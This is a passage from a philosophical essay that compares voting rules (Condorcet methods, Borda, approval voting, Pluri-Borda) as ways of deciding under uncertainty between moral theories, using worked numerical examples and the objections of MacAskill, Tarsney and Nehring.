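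Condorcet proposed much the same remedy for three options. When the three majority verdicts conflict, he would keep the two with the largest majorities. In Jason's case, that means dropping B's victory over C, the narrowest of the three, which leaves C above A and A above B.

Instant-runoff voting does less well here. A and B tie for the fewest first choices, with 30 each. If the rule strikes out A, A's delegates move to B, who wins by 60 to 40. If it strikes out B, B's delegates move to C, who wins by 70 to 30. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy strikes out all the tied options at once, which leaves only C. So who gets the job may depend on how the rule handles a tie for last place.

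MacAskill and colleagues use Simpson–Kramer as their standard example because it is simple, but they consider two more complex methods better. Ranked Pairs, devised by Nicolaus Tideman, goes through the majority verdicts from the largest to the smallest, accepting each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Markus Schulze's method compares chains of victories. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a chain from A to C, as strong as the weaker of the two victories. An option wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

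With exactly three options, these refinements make no difference. Brandt and colleagues show that Simpson–Kramer, Ranked Pairs, Schulze's method and several others then always select the same winners. They can differ when there are four. Suppose that 51 of 100 delegates rank D last and 49 rank it first, and that both groups divide almost evenly between the three rotated rankings of A, B and C. The numbers can work out as follows:

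- A beats B by 67 to 33.
- B beats C by 67 to 33.
- C beats A by 66 to 34.
- A, B and C each beat D by 51 to 49.

Simpson–Kramer selects D, because D's worst defeat is by only two votes, even though D loses to every other option. Ranked Pairs accepts the victories of A over B and B over C, rejects C's victory over A, and selects A. Schulze's method also selects A, because the chain from A through B to C has a strength of 67, while C's victory over A has a strength of only 66. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method cannot select an option that loses all its comparisons, and they handle clones better than Simpson–Kramer does.

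### Narrow wins and large wins

All these methods choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The usual argument for this is that the choice is stable. Brandt and colleagues observe that if a group chooses anything else, a majority who all prefer the same alternative can join forces to overturn the decision. A similar argument applies to a single mind, even though it contains nobody who could revolt. If Julia chooses a retrial, she can say of any other option that it is probably worse. If she chose to convict or acquit, she would have to admit that she knew of a particular alternative that was probably better.

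People also favour Condorcet methods because they offer few opportunities for tactical voting. MacAskill and colleagues give this no weight in the moral case, where the decision-maker fills in every ballot herself.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the case against Condorcet methods with a tennis tournament in which everyone plays everyone. Player A wins every match, but only in final-set tiebreaks. Player B loses to A by two points and beats all the others in straight sets. A is the champion under a Condorcet method, but B is the champion under a method that counts points over the whole tournament. MacAskill and colleagues don't find it obvious which is the better model for moral uncertainty. They conclude only that one shouldn't dismiss a rule just because it sometimes fails to select the Condorcet winner.

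The analogy may make the case for B look stronger than it is. Straight-set wins over other players are evidence of how well a player plays, but a large majority for B over a third act isn't obviously evidence that B is better than A, which narrowly beat it. A's narrow majority is weak evidence too, though. If Julia thought A was 50.6% likely to be better than B, it wouldn't be foolish for her to choose between them on some other basis.

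Condorcet himself constructed a profile with almost exactly that majority. It has 81 voters:

| Ranking, best first | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 |
| A, C, B | 1 |
| B, A, C | 29 |
| B, C, A | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| C, B, A | 1 |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 69 to 12. A and B each come last 11 times, but B comes first 39 times and second 31 times, while A comes first 31 times and second 39 times. Any method that awards points by position, with more for first place than for second, will therefore rank B above A.

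The mathematician Donald Saari used this profile in what is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most persuasive argument against always electing the Condorcet winner. Thirty of the voters form a perfect cycle, in which ten rank the options A, B, C, ten rank them B, C, A, and ten rank them C, A, B. Another three form a cycle in the opposite direction. Each group treats the three options symmetrically, so it seems natural to let its votes cancel out. That leaves 48 voters, of whom 28 rank the options B, A, C and 20 rank them A, B, C, so B clearly wins among them.

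MacAskill and colleagues rely on the same thought when they judge Jason's case. Removing 30 delegates from each of his theories as a balanced cycle leaves only ten consequentialist delegates, who want C. Simpson–Kramer happens to select C too. But Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki have proved that no rule that always selects the Condorcet winner can ignore all balanced cycles. Anyone convinced by the symmetry argument in Jason's case therefore has a reason to doubt Condorcet methods.

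A defender of those methods can deny that the cyclic voters cancel out. Of the thirty in the large cycle, twenty prefer A to B and ten prefer B to A. They look evenly balanced only because C is on the list. If C became impossible, they would give A a lead of ten votes, and it seems odd to ignore that lead because of an option that is neither A nor B. This is a good reply, but the disagreement then depends largely on whether a third option should affect the choice between the other two. Kenneth Arrow's theorem implies that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy every plausible demand of this kind.

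Balanced cycles cause another difficulty when two parliaments merge. In an example that Brandt and colleagues use, the first group has six voters, two with each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In the second group, two voters rank the options A, C, B and one ranks them C, A, B, so A is the Condorcet winner. The first group's votes are symmetric between the options, so suppose it breaks the tie in favour of A. Both groups now choose A. If they pool their votes, however, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, and every Condorcet method must select C. Two ethics committees that had each recommended A would find it hard to explain why they recommended C together. Breaking the first group's tie differently doesn't help, because relabelling the options in the second group can produce the same conflict.

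MacAskill and colleagues reject Condorcet methods for a different reason. When there are four or more options, raising one's credence in a theory can make these methods switch to an option that the theory ranks lower.

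## Adding up ranks: the Borda rule

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule in place of Condorcet methods. It uses the same pairwise votes but adds them all up, so a large victory counts for more than a narrow one. An option's total is the sum of its scores from the separate theories, each weighted by credence:

Score of x = sum over theories of credence × (options ranked below x − options ranked above x)

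The option with the highest score is the most appropriate. With three options and no ties, first place is worth 2 points, second place 0 and last place −2. In Julia's parliament of 100, conviction comes first on 35 ballots and last on 65, so it scores 70 − 130 = −60. A retrial comes first on 34 and second on the rest, so it scores 68. Acquittal comes first on 31 and last on 35, so it scores −8.

Adding up votes by rival option instead of by theory gives the same totals. Each option ranked below x on a delegate's ballot counts as a pairwise vote for x, and each option ranked above x counts as a pairwise vote against it. The Borda score of x is therefore the sum of its pairwise margins, where a margin is the votes for x minus the votes for the rival option.

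| Option | Margin against conviction | Margin against retrial | Margin against acquittal | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: convict | – | −30 | −30 | −60 |
| B: retrial | +30 | – | +38 | +68 |
| C: acquit | +30 | −38 | – | −8 |

When there are no ties, a simpler count gives the same order. Each option gets one point for every option below it, so first place is worth 2, second place 1 and last place 0. On this count the retrial has 34 × 2 + 35 + 31 = 134 points, acquittal has 96 and conviction has 70.

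The longer definition is useful when a theory ranks options equally. Kira's anti-pork delegates, who are neutral between linguine and curry, each give those dishes +1 and the pork pie −2. These points add up to zero, as they do on every other ballot. The simple count would give 1, 1 and 0, which adds up to 2, while the points from a full ranking of three dishes add up to 3. MacAskill and colleagues want the total to be the same for every theory, because otherwise some theories would arbitrarily have more voting power. Gehrlein and Lepelley found in *The Impact of Voter Indifference* that a Borda rule extended to allow ties does better in elections than the alternative of making voters break their ties at random, which works very poorly.

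Each margin for one option is an equal margin against another, so the scores add up to zero. As Brandt and colleagues note, a Condorcet winner has only positive margins, so it always scores above the average of zero, but it need not score highest. An option that loses every comparison has a negative score, so it cannot win under the Borda rule, though it can under Simpson–Kramer.

### Overruling a majority

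Julia's retrial is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. The two rules produce different winners in a parliament where 51 delegates rank the options A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A.

| Option | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| B | 51 | 98 | 149 |
| C | 0 | 49 | 49 |

A has an absolute majority of first choices, so it wins under plurality voting, instant-runoff voting and every Condorcet method. But B wins easily under the Borda rule.

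Larger majorities can lose too. Suppose a bloc ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. With n options, B wins unless the bloc has at least (n − 1)/n of the delegates, which is two thirds when there are three options. With ten options, a bloc of 89 delegates out of 100 loses, because A gets 89 × 9 = 801 points and B gets 89 × 8 + 11 × 9 = 811.

Fifty-one citizens who agree on a first choice may reasonably ask why they were refused it. But if the delegates represent one person's doubts, the only question is whether B is a sensible choice for her. She thinks A is 51% likely to be the best option and 49% likely to be the worst, and she is certain that B is at least second best. The same pattern made conviction look like a poor choice for Julia, so anyone persuaded by it there has some reason to accept B here.

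This case differs from Julia's in two ways, though. Julia thought that a retrial was probably better than a conviction, whereas this person thinks that A is probably better than B. Also, B wins only because C is on the list, even though all 100 delegates agree that C is worse than B. If C became unavailable, A would win by 51 to 49.

The result is easy to accept at 51 to 49, when A has only a bare majority, but harder at 89 to 11. In that case, the rule moves the outcome down one place for 89 delegates and up nine places for the other 11, which is a good exchange only if nine places amount to much more than one. The rule's defenders and critics disagree mainly about whether a ranking alone can support that judgment.

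### More credence, better results

MacAskill and colleagues rest their case on general conditions rather than examples, since they might have overlooked an example that counts against their own rule. They consider a setting where every theory supplies only a ranking, and say that two things should then determine how appropriate an option is: how high the theories rank it, and how much credence the decision-maker has in those theories.

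They derive from this a requirement called Updating Consistency. Suppose a theory and the decision procedure both rank A above B. If the decision-maker then becomes more confident in that theory and lowers her credence in all the others in proportion, the procedure must still rank A above B. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill calls this the key reason he prefers the Borda rule.

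The Borda rule passes this test because a new delegate for a theory gives more points to the options that the theory ranks higher. If A was ahead of B and the new delegate prefers A, A's lead grows. The same reasoning covers every scoring rule, meaning any rule that awards fixed points for each place in a ranking and never awards more for a lower place.

When there are four or more options, a voter can sometimes get a better result under any Condorcet method by staying at home. Hervé Moulin proved this in 1988, and theorists call it the no-show paradox. According to *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016), his theorem applies whenever there are at least four options and 25 voters. Brandt and colleagues report that later work reduced the 25 to 12, which is the lowest number possible.

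The voter added in Moulin's result may have a ranking that no existing voter has, whereas Updating Consistency concerns extra delegates for a theory that already has some. We can close this gap by first adding one delegate for each of the 24 possible rankings of four options. These delegates cancel out in every pairwise comparison, so they don't change which option is the Condorcet winner. Any delegate added later will then have the same ranking as one already in the parliament, so Moulin's result applies to Updating Consistency too.

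MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the failure with a case they call Tactical Decisions. A military commander must take aid to a distant town through enemy territory. She has 100 soldiers, the enemy has 100 in the area, and she can proceed in four ways.

| Option | Others killed | Her soldiers who survive | Enemy soldiers who survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bomb a hospital to distract the enemy | 10 civilians | 100 | 100 |
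| B: bomb an ammunition factory to limit the fighting | 10 engineers | 90 | 90 |
| C: go through only moderately well armed | None | 75 | 75 |
| D: go through heavily armed | None | 95 | 0 |

She divides her credence between five theories, which we can picture as having 16 delegates at first. After she hears new arguments for the last theory, its delegates increase from one to five, bringing the total to 20.

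| Theory | Delegates before | Delegates after | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism: minimise deaths | 5 | 5 | A, B, C, D |
| Partialist consequentialism: the same, but enemy soldiers' deaths don't matter | 3 | 3 | D, A, B, C |
| Mild non-consequentialism: as the partialist view, but killing someone as a means is slightly worse than letting someone die in battle | 3 | 3 | D, A, C, B |
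| Moderate non-consequentialism: all deaths matter, but one must not kill civilians as a means | 4 | 4 | B, C, D, A |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism: one must not kill civilians or engineers as a means | 1 | 5 | C, D, B, A |

The Simpson–Kramer rule selects the option whose worst defeat is smallest, while the Borda rule selects the option with the most points. Here are both measures, using the simple count for Borda points.

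| Option | Worst defeat before | Worst defeat after | Borda points before | Borda points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 26 | 30 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 19 | 31 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 24 | 32 |

Under Simpson–Kramer the commander first chooses D and then B. Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism ranks D above B, so her greater confidence in it has made the result worse by its own standards. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method make the same switch. Under the Borda rule she moves from A, which that theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second. (A footnote in the book gives the theory a weight of 4 after the update, where the text gives 5. With 4, B finishes ahead of C, but D wins either way.)

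The failure occurs because D's worst defeat is against C, while B's is initially against A. The new delegates prefer C to D, which makes D's worst defeat larger, and B to A, which makes B's smaller. Their preference for D over B doesn't change the size of either defeat. One can follow the results as the theory's share of the delegates grows and the other theories' shares shrink in proportion.

| Share of thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | Simpson–Kramer selects | Borda selects |
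|---|---|---|
| Below about 12% | D | A |
| About 12% to 17% | B | B |
| About 17% to 29% | B | D |
| Above about 29% | C | C |

Under the Borda rule, the result moves up the theory's ranking from last place to first. Under Simpson–Kramer, it moves from second place to third, then to first.

This is strong evidence against Condorcet methods as general procedures, but it does not apply to the cases of Julia and Jason, because Simpson–Kramer satisfies Updating Consistency when there are only three options. New delegates for a theory improve both margins of its first choice and worsen both margins of its last choice. The middle option cannot gain more than the first choice or lose more than the last, so if the theory prefers one option to another and that option is ahead, it stays ahead. Brandt and colleagues prove that, among Condorcet methods that depend only on the proportions of the rankings,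 only Simpson–Kramer and its refinements avoid the no-show paradox with three options. Duncan Black's rule, which selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, is not among them. So Updating Consistency gives no reason to prefer Borda to Simpson–Kramer in the 51-to-49 case, where the two disagree.

### Why second place is worth half

Many rules satisfy Updating Consistency. Plurality voting does because it is a scoring rule, with 1 point for first place and none for any other place. MacAskill and colleagues exclude it by requiring that each lower place earn fewer points than the one above. That still allows a rule that awards 10, 9 and 0 points for first, second and third place, or one that awards 10, 1 and 0.

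To arrive at the Borda rule, they then add a condition called Cancellation, which H. P. Young introduced for elections in 1974. Cancellation requires that all the options be equally appropriate if, for every pair of them, the decision-maker thinks either is equally likely to be the better one. Young proved that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that satisfies this condition.

One profile proves this for three options. Suppose 50 delegates rank the options A, B, C and 50 rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is a tie. If first place is worth 2 points, second place s and last place 0, then A and C average 1 point per delegate and B averages s. Cancellation therefore holds only if s is 1, halfway between the scores for first and last place.

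That profile also gives a reason to doubt the condition. If Julia were evenly divided between utilitarianism and deontology, the Borda rule would treat conviction, a retrial and acquittal as equally appropriate. Many people would say she should order the retrial, because it is certain not to be the worst option. A rule that awarded 2, 1.5 and 0 points would select the retrial and would also satisfy Updating Consistency.

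MacAskill and colleagues consider this objection and describe the preference for the middle option as the ranking equivalent of risk aversion. They favour maximising expected choiceworthiness where it can be used. That approach is risk-neutral, and they see no reason to be more cautious when theories supply only rankings.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because this kind of neutrality makes sense for amounts. Someone who is neutral about risk values a certain gain of one unit the same as an even chance of two units or nothing. Being neutral about ranks in the same way requires assuming that second place lies halfway between first and last, which an ordinal theory doesn't imply. A small change would break the tie in Julia's case. If she moved one delegate from each side to common-sense morality, the retrial would win with 102 points, against 100 for acquittal and 98 for conviction. But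 the problem remains whenever the value of second place decides the result.

The Borda rule also avoids the trouble that Condorcet methods have with merging committees, because an option with the most points in each of two groups still has the most when their points are added. In the example of the two ethics committees, the six voters in a balanced cycle give each option 6 points, and the other committee gives A 5 points, C 4 and B none. Together they still favour A, with 11 points to C's 10 and B's 6.

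The rule also ignores balanced cycles, since each option in such a cycle comes once in every place. Saari made this a large part of his case for Borda. Risse (2005), in *Why the Count de Borda Cannot Beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, finds no fault in Saari's mathematics but argues that it doesn't support his philosophical conclusion that Borda is the uniquely reasonable way to combine rankings.

### Amounts hidden in the ranks

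Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, generalises the doubt about second place. He thinks the Borda rule makes sense only if the rankings reflect underlying amounts, such as strengths of preference. Human voters' rankings often do. If a voter's preferences between neighbouring candidates are usually of similar strength, a candidate's place on the ballot roughly indicates how much the voter likes her, so adding up places roughly adds up preferences.

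No similar argument can justify the rule for a theory that really has no amounts, and MacAskill and colleagues themselves think Kant's theory has none. Tarsney asks why, for such a theory, being third from last should add exactly twice as much to an option's score as being second from last. The factor of two comes from the simple count and disappears if last place is worth a negative number. But a version of his question remains, because both ways of scoring make every step down the ranking the same size.

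Tarsney finds further evidence in the treatment of ties. In 2014 MacAskill proposed rescaling each theory's Borda scores so that all theories have the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A ballot with scores of 2, 0 and −2 has a variance of 8/3, while an anti-pork ballot with scores of 1, 1 and −2 has a variance of 2. Multiplying the anti-pork scores by about 1.15 makes the variances equal, so Kira's 20 delegates count as 23. Tarsney objects that an ordering has no variance, so the adjustment explicitly treats it as a set of amounts. This objection does not apply to the Borda rule without the adjustment.

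A defender can answer the main charge by going back to the pairwise margins, which depend only on how much credence favours one option over another, not on how much better any theory takes an option to be. The equal steps between ranks then have a modest explanation in a condition that Kelly and Qi (2018) study in *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences*. If one voter ranks x just above y, another ranks y just above x, and both swap the pair, the group's choice should stay the same. Kelly and Qi show that, for a fixed number of voters, Borda is the only scoring rule that satisfies this condition.

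The condition does not compare the sizes of any gaps. The two swaps leave every pairwise vote unchanged, so anyone who thinks that only pairwise votes matter must accept the condition. On this view, the Borda rule uses equal steps because a scoring rule can depend on pairwise votes alone only if its steps are equal.

One reason to add up the margins comes from probability. If we pick a theory at random in proportion to Julia's credences, and compare a retrial with one of the other two options, also picked at random, the chance that the theory ranks the retrial higher is 134 out of 200, or 67%. The figures for acquittal and conviction are 48% and 35%. The Borda rule selects the option with the best chance of beating a random rival, which is a purely ordinal criterion.

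But one can fairly ask why Julia should care about a random rival when she knows exactly what the rivals are. Comparing each option with a random rival also means that the standard for judging options changes whenever the list of rivals does. This is close to Tarsney's second objection, that the rule's verdict can depend on whether one describes an act as one option or as several. MacAskill's remedy is to weight options by a measure of their size, but Tarsney doubts that anyone can define such a measure naturally without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation.

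The economist Eric Maskin defends the Borda rule by relaxing one of Arrow's conditions. Arrow required that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two. Maskin lets it depend also on how many other options each member places between them, and he shows that Borda then follows from a few conditions about equal treatment and responsiveness. He argues for the change on the grounds that a good voting rule should respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. This supports using Borda for votes among people, but not for a person whose moral theories have no strengths of preference.

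Tarsney's charge therefore succeeds against the most natural argument for the Borda rule but not against the rule itself. The rule can be derived without mentioning amounts, from Updating Consistency, Cancellation, and the assumption that each step down a ranking lowers an option's score. Someone who rejects Cancellation as too tolerant of extreme options still has a family of scoring rules, but no ordinal reason to choose one of them.

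### Declining to choose

Tarsney proposes returning to pairwise voting and accepting that it will often leave several options open. When no pairwise vote is a tie, option A covers option B if A beats B and everything that B beats. The McKelvey uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers, and Tarsney's rule permits any of them. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only uncovered option, so Julia must order the retrial.

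Tarsney argues that this rule mostly avoids the objection from changing credences, and the commander's case supports this. Before the update, B covers C, because B beats both C and D, the only option that C beats. Nothing covers A, B or D, so she may choose any of them. After the update, A covers B and nothing covers the others, so she may choose A, C or D. The theory that gained credence ranks the options C, D, B, A, so its first choice, C, has replaced its third choice, B, among the options she may choose.

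However, the rule excludes very few options. The commander has five theories, exact credences and four options, and she learns only that one of the four is inappropriate. Brandt and colleagues show that whenever three options form a cycle, all three are uncovered. Jason could therefore hire any of his applicants, although one of them has ten points more first-choice support than the others. The uncovered set depends only on which option wins each pairwise vote, not on the size of the majority. There is no obvious reason to ignore that size, since it is a fact about credences and not about amounts of value, though someone who shares Tarsney's scruples may think that bare rankings justify nothing more than the uncovered set.

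### Theories that cannot compare two options

MacAskill and colleagues apply the Borda rule only to theories that rank every option, and they set incomparable options aside. But some theories hold that two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Tarsney gives the example of a choice between caring for an ailing parent and joining the Resistance. A slightly kinder way of caring for the parent would not make that option better than joining the Resistance, although it would have if the two had been equally good.

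Suppose a theory ranks attentive care (A) above careless care (B) and regards joining the Resistance (C) as incomparable with both. The natural way to extend the Borda score is to count only the options that the theory definitely places above or below the one being scored. A then scores 1, C scores 0 and B scores −1. Someone certain of this theory would have to conclude that attentive care is more appropriate than joining the Resistance, which the theory denies.

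The theory also loses influence, because the gap between its highest and lowest scores is 2 instead of 4. It isn't clear whether to correct for this. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, study rules that weight each voter by how many pairs she has ranked. They show that a limited principle of majority rule requires every voter to have the same weight, but a principle about like-minded voters who form a pact before the election leads to a different conclusion.

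The philosopher Lee Elkin argued in 2024 that an extended Borda rule fails to handle incomplete rankings and that people attracted to the voting approach should use approval voting instead. In the Resistance example, delegates can approve both attentive care and joining up without comparing the two. Elkin also values the method's simplicity.

Tarsney notes that when every theory only sorts options into permissible and impermissible, approval voting and the Borda rule agree, and both reduce to My Favourite Option. If a theory permits k of n options, each permitted option scores n − k and each forbidden one scores −k, a difference of n whatever the value of k. So the higher the credence that an option is permissible, the higher its Borda score.

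The rules can give different results when theories rank options more finely, because approval voting then needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable options, and the result can depend entirely on where that line falls. Electowiki's *Approval voting* gives an example with 15 honest voters. Six rank the options A, B, C, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A.

| Who approves a second option | A | B | C | Winner |
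|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Only the four who rank C first | 6 | 9 | 4 | B |
| Only the five who rank B first | 6 | 5 | 9 | C |

The rankings are the same in every row, so B is always both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, with 20 points against 13 for C and 12 for A. Supporters of approval voting consider the variation a merit, since approval ballots record a distinction that rankings omit. They have a point in a moral parliament, because a theory includes a standard for which acts are permissible, and the delegates do not have to invent the line between acts they approve and acts they don't.

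But many theories set a very high bar for permissibility. If only the best option is permissible, as MacAskill and colleagues generally assume, each of Julia's delegates can approve only one verdict, and conviction wins again. If every theory also permitted its second choice, the retrial would win with all 100 votes, ahead of 65 for acquittal and 35 for conviction.

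## Adding, splitting and removing options

If Julia could not call a retrial, the 34 common-sense delegates would side with the deontologists, and she would acquit Smith by 65 votes to 35. Adding the retrial takes those 34 votes from acquittal, so conviction wins the plurality vote with 35. The result changes even though no delegate has changed their preference between acquittal and conviction.

Voting theorists call this vote splitting. It often happens between clones, which are options that every theory ranks next to each other, as all three of Julia's theories do with a retrial and an acquittal. Clones can be quite different acts, because only the rankings matter. Dividing an option can change the result of a vote among delegates, but dividing a theory into variants, as Sophie did with utilitarianism, makes no difference.

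### Two opposite failures

Suppose 60 delegates prefer B to A and 40 prefer A to B. Then suppose there are two ways of doing B, B1 and B2, and each group of delegates divides evenly over which is better. Under plurality voting, B1 and B2 get 30 votes each and A wins with 40, although 60 delegates rank A last. My Favourite Option avoids this problem if B's supporters consider both versions permissible, because each version then has the support of all 60.

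The Borda rule fails in the other direction. This time 60 delegates prefer A to B, and someone adds B', a version of B that every theory ranks just below B.

| Ranking, best first | Delegates | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B' | 60 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| B, B', A | 40 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 140 | 40 |

Without B', A would win by 60 points to 40. Adding B' gives B an extra point from every delegate but gives A an extra point from only 60 of them, so B wins. Variants of an option hurt it under plurality voting, whereas slightly worse variants help it under the Borda rule. The Borda rule copes with the first case, giving B1 and B2 110 points each and A 80, and plurality voting copes with the second, where A wins with 60 votes.

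Pairwise rules get both cases right. In the first, B1 and B2 each beat A by 60 to 40 and tie with each other, so the agent does one of the two versions of B. In the second, A beats both B and B' by 60 to 40.

Some pairwise rules are not clone-proof. In the earlier example where 51 delegates ranked D last and 49 ranked it first, the other three options, A, B and C, were clones that formed a cycle with large majorities. Any one of them alone would have beaten D by 51 to 49, but with all three on the list Simpson–Kramer selects D. Ranked Pairs, Schulze's method and instant-runoff voting are clone-proof. In the first case, instant-runoff voting strikes out B1 or B2 and passes its votes to the other, provided it breaks the tie for last place by striking out only one. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill says he prefers Schulze's method to Borda for real elections, partly because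 it is clone-proof.

### Padding the list

Adding one option was enough to overturn a majority of 60, and adding more can overturn larger majorities. An option is dominated if there is another that every theory ranks above it, and Pareto-efficient otherwise. *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018) shows that adding enough dominated options can make any Pareto-efficient option the Borda winner.

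Someone can make X win by adding enough options that every theory ranks just below X. Each added option gives X a point from all 100 delegates, but gives a rival Y a point only from the delegates who prefer Y to X. X therefore gains one point on Y for every delegate who prefers X to Y. Since X is Pareto-efficient, at least one delegate prefers it to each rival, so X eventually overtakes them all.

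Nehring's later slides give a more extreme version of the earlier case of 89 delegates against 11. In it, 99% of the electorate ranks A first, B second and a string of inferior options below them, while the other 1% ranks B first, then the inferior options, and A last. With 100 delegates, B wins once there are more than 98 inferior options, even though no delegate ranks any of them first.

Nehring considers whether the added options are evidence of how good B is. If they are just B with a few pennies thrown away, anyone could have predicted where the delegates would rank them, so they add no information. If they are unrelated acts that happen to come just below B, then B's success against them may be a slight reason to think better of it. But it is hard to believe that a slight reason, repeated a hundred times, should outweigh the views of 99 delegates.

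One remedy is to delete dominated options before counting. This makes A win again in both examples, but a change in one delegate's ranking can undo it. Suppose that in the 60-to-40 case one of the 60 delegates who rank A first prefers B' to B. B' is then no longer dominated, so it stays on the list, and B beats A by 139 points to 120.

Nehring proposes a different remedy, the Pluri-Borda rule, which weights an option's margin over each rival by the share of delegates who rank that rival first. No delegate ranks B' first, so comparisons with B' have zero weight and A wins. Under this rule, an option's score is the chance that a randomly chosen delegate prefers it to the favourite of another randomly chosen delegate, with half credit when that favourite is the option itself.

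However, the Pluri-Borda rule is not monotonic. Suppose 51 delegates rank the options A, B, C, 29 rank them B, C, A, and 20 rank them C, B, A. The rule selects B, largely because B does so well against C. If the 20 then move B up to first place, no delegate ranks C first, so C's weight falls to zero and A wins by its bare majority over B. Nehring accepts this because there is, in Nehring's view, good reason for the weights to change. But MacAskill and colleagues excluded instant-runoff voting for the same fault, so the remedy is unlikely to satisfy them.

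### Independence and contraction

Two easily confused conditions are meant to rule out this kind of interference. For a fixed list of options, independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the overall ranking of X and Y to depend only on how each voter ranks X against Y, even if voters' rankings of other options change. Contraction Consistency requires that if we remove some options the rule did not select, and voters' rankings of the rest stay the same, the rule still selects exactly the same options as before.

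MacAskill illustrates Contraction Consistency with ice cream. You prefer blueberry to strawberry, then discover that the restaurant also has chocolate, and switch to strawberry. This looks irrational if your opinion of blueberry and strawberry hasn't changed. Choosing this way would also imply that you should spend resources finding out whether an option is available when you already know you won't take it.

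The Borda rule violates the condition in Jason's case. It selects applicant C, with 110 points against 100 for A and 90 for B, but if A withdraws, B beats C by 60 to 40. Simpson–Kramer also switches from C to B. Any rule that follows the majority between two options and selects a single winner from a cycle must change its choice after some withdrawal. One of the other applicants beats the winner by majority, and that applicant is selected if the third withdraws.

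MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how serious this objection is. They think it would be reasonable to find it compelling, but they reject two common reasons for insisting on the condition. They doubt that agents who violate the condition can be exploited through a series of trades, and they set tactical voting aside here too.

They also consider the Broad Borda rule, which scores an option against every conceivable option, so scores don't change when an applicant withdraws. The Narrow Borda rule scores an option only against the others available in the present decision. But nobody can say where hiring a particular graduate ranks among all conceivable acts. The Broad rule can also select B over A when a theory with 99% credence ranks A slightly above B and a theory with 1% credence ranks B far above A. MacAskill thinks this is "faking" amounts that the theories don't have. He and his co-authors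 tentatively prefer the Narrow version.

A voting rule can satisfy Contraction Consistency if it can leave the choice open, so MacAskill's description of the condition's failure as a problem for every voting analogue is too strong. Nehring discusses one such rule, the Essential Set, which allows any option that has a chance of being drawn in some lottery that no option beats on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the rule selects it. Otherwise it leaves at least three options open, and in Jason's case it allows all three applicants.

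### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that some conflict of this sort is unavoidable. As Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, sets it out, the theorem concerns rules that turn the voters' rankings into one overall ranking. With three or more options, no such rule satisfies all four of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces an overall ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
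- The Pareto principle: if every voter ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow's theorem applies to moral theories as well as to people. It still holds when credences are unequal, because none of its conditions requires voters to count equally. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence, but it can produce cycles and so does not always yield a ranking. Plurality, instant-runoff and Borda always yield a ranking but violate independence. For any given credences, My Favourite Theory copies one theory's ranking, so it violates non-dictatorship. It satisfies all the other conditions if the favourite theory ranks every option. Non-dictatorship is less obviously important for theories than for citizens, because a theory that loses every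 vote is not wronged.

The theorem implies that every rule must fail for some profile, but a person with purely ordinal theories can still use a rule in cases where it doesn't fail. Julia's pairwise votes, for example, produce a consistent ranking, with the retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last. Some violations of independence may also be less serious than others. A rule that changes its verdict only when a new option creates a cycle is much less sensitive to the list of options than one whose verdict a hundred unwanted options can overturn.

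Arrow allowed only rankings as input. If the input is instead each theory's amount of support for each option, measured on a common scale, maximising expected choiceworthiness satisfies the corresponding versions of all four conditions. The average for A depends only on the theories' support for A, so adding B' cannot change it.

Amounts without a common scale don't give the same protection. One way to combine them is to rescale the theories so that their amounts have equal variance over the available options, but each theory's variance before rescaling depends on which options are listed. MacAskill and colleagues describe two theories that both have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two equivalent versions raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so after rescaling the second theory loses influence relative to the first.

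### Relaxing independence

Maskin relaxes Arrow's independence condition to defend the Borda rule, but he thinks the best justification for the condition is that it prevents vote splitting. In his example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump first, 35% Kasich and 25% Rubio. Trump wins under plurality rule, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first choices away from Kasich. Maskin's weaker condition still prevents this kind of vote splitting, but it lets the group's ranking of two options depend on how many other options voters rank between them.

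The Borda rule satisfies the weaker condition, yet B' can still change the winner. This is possible because Maskin defines a spoiler as an option that changes the result when some voters move it from last place to first. B' never comes first, but it changes the winner by moving to a place between B and A on 40 ballots, which the weaker condition allows.

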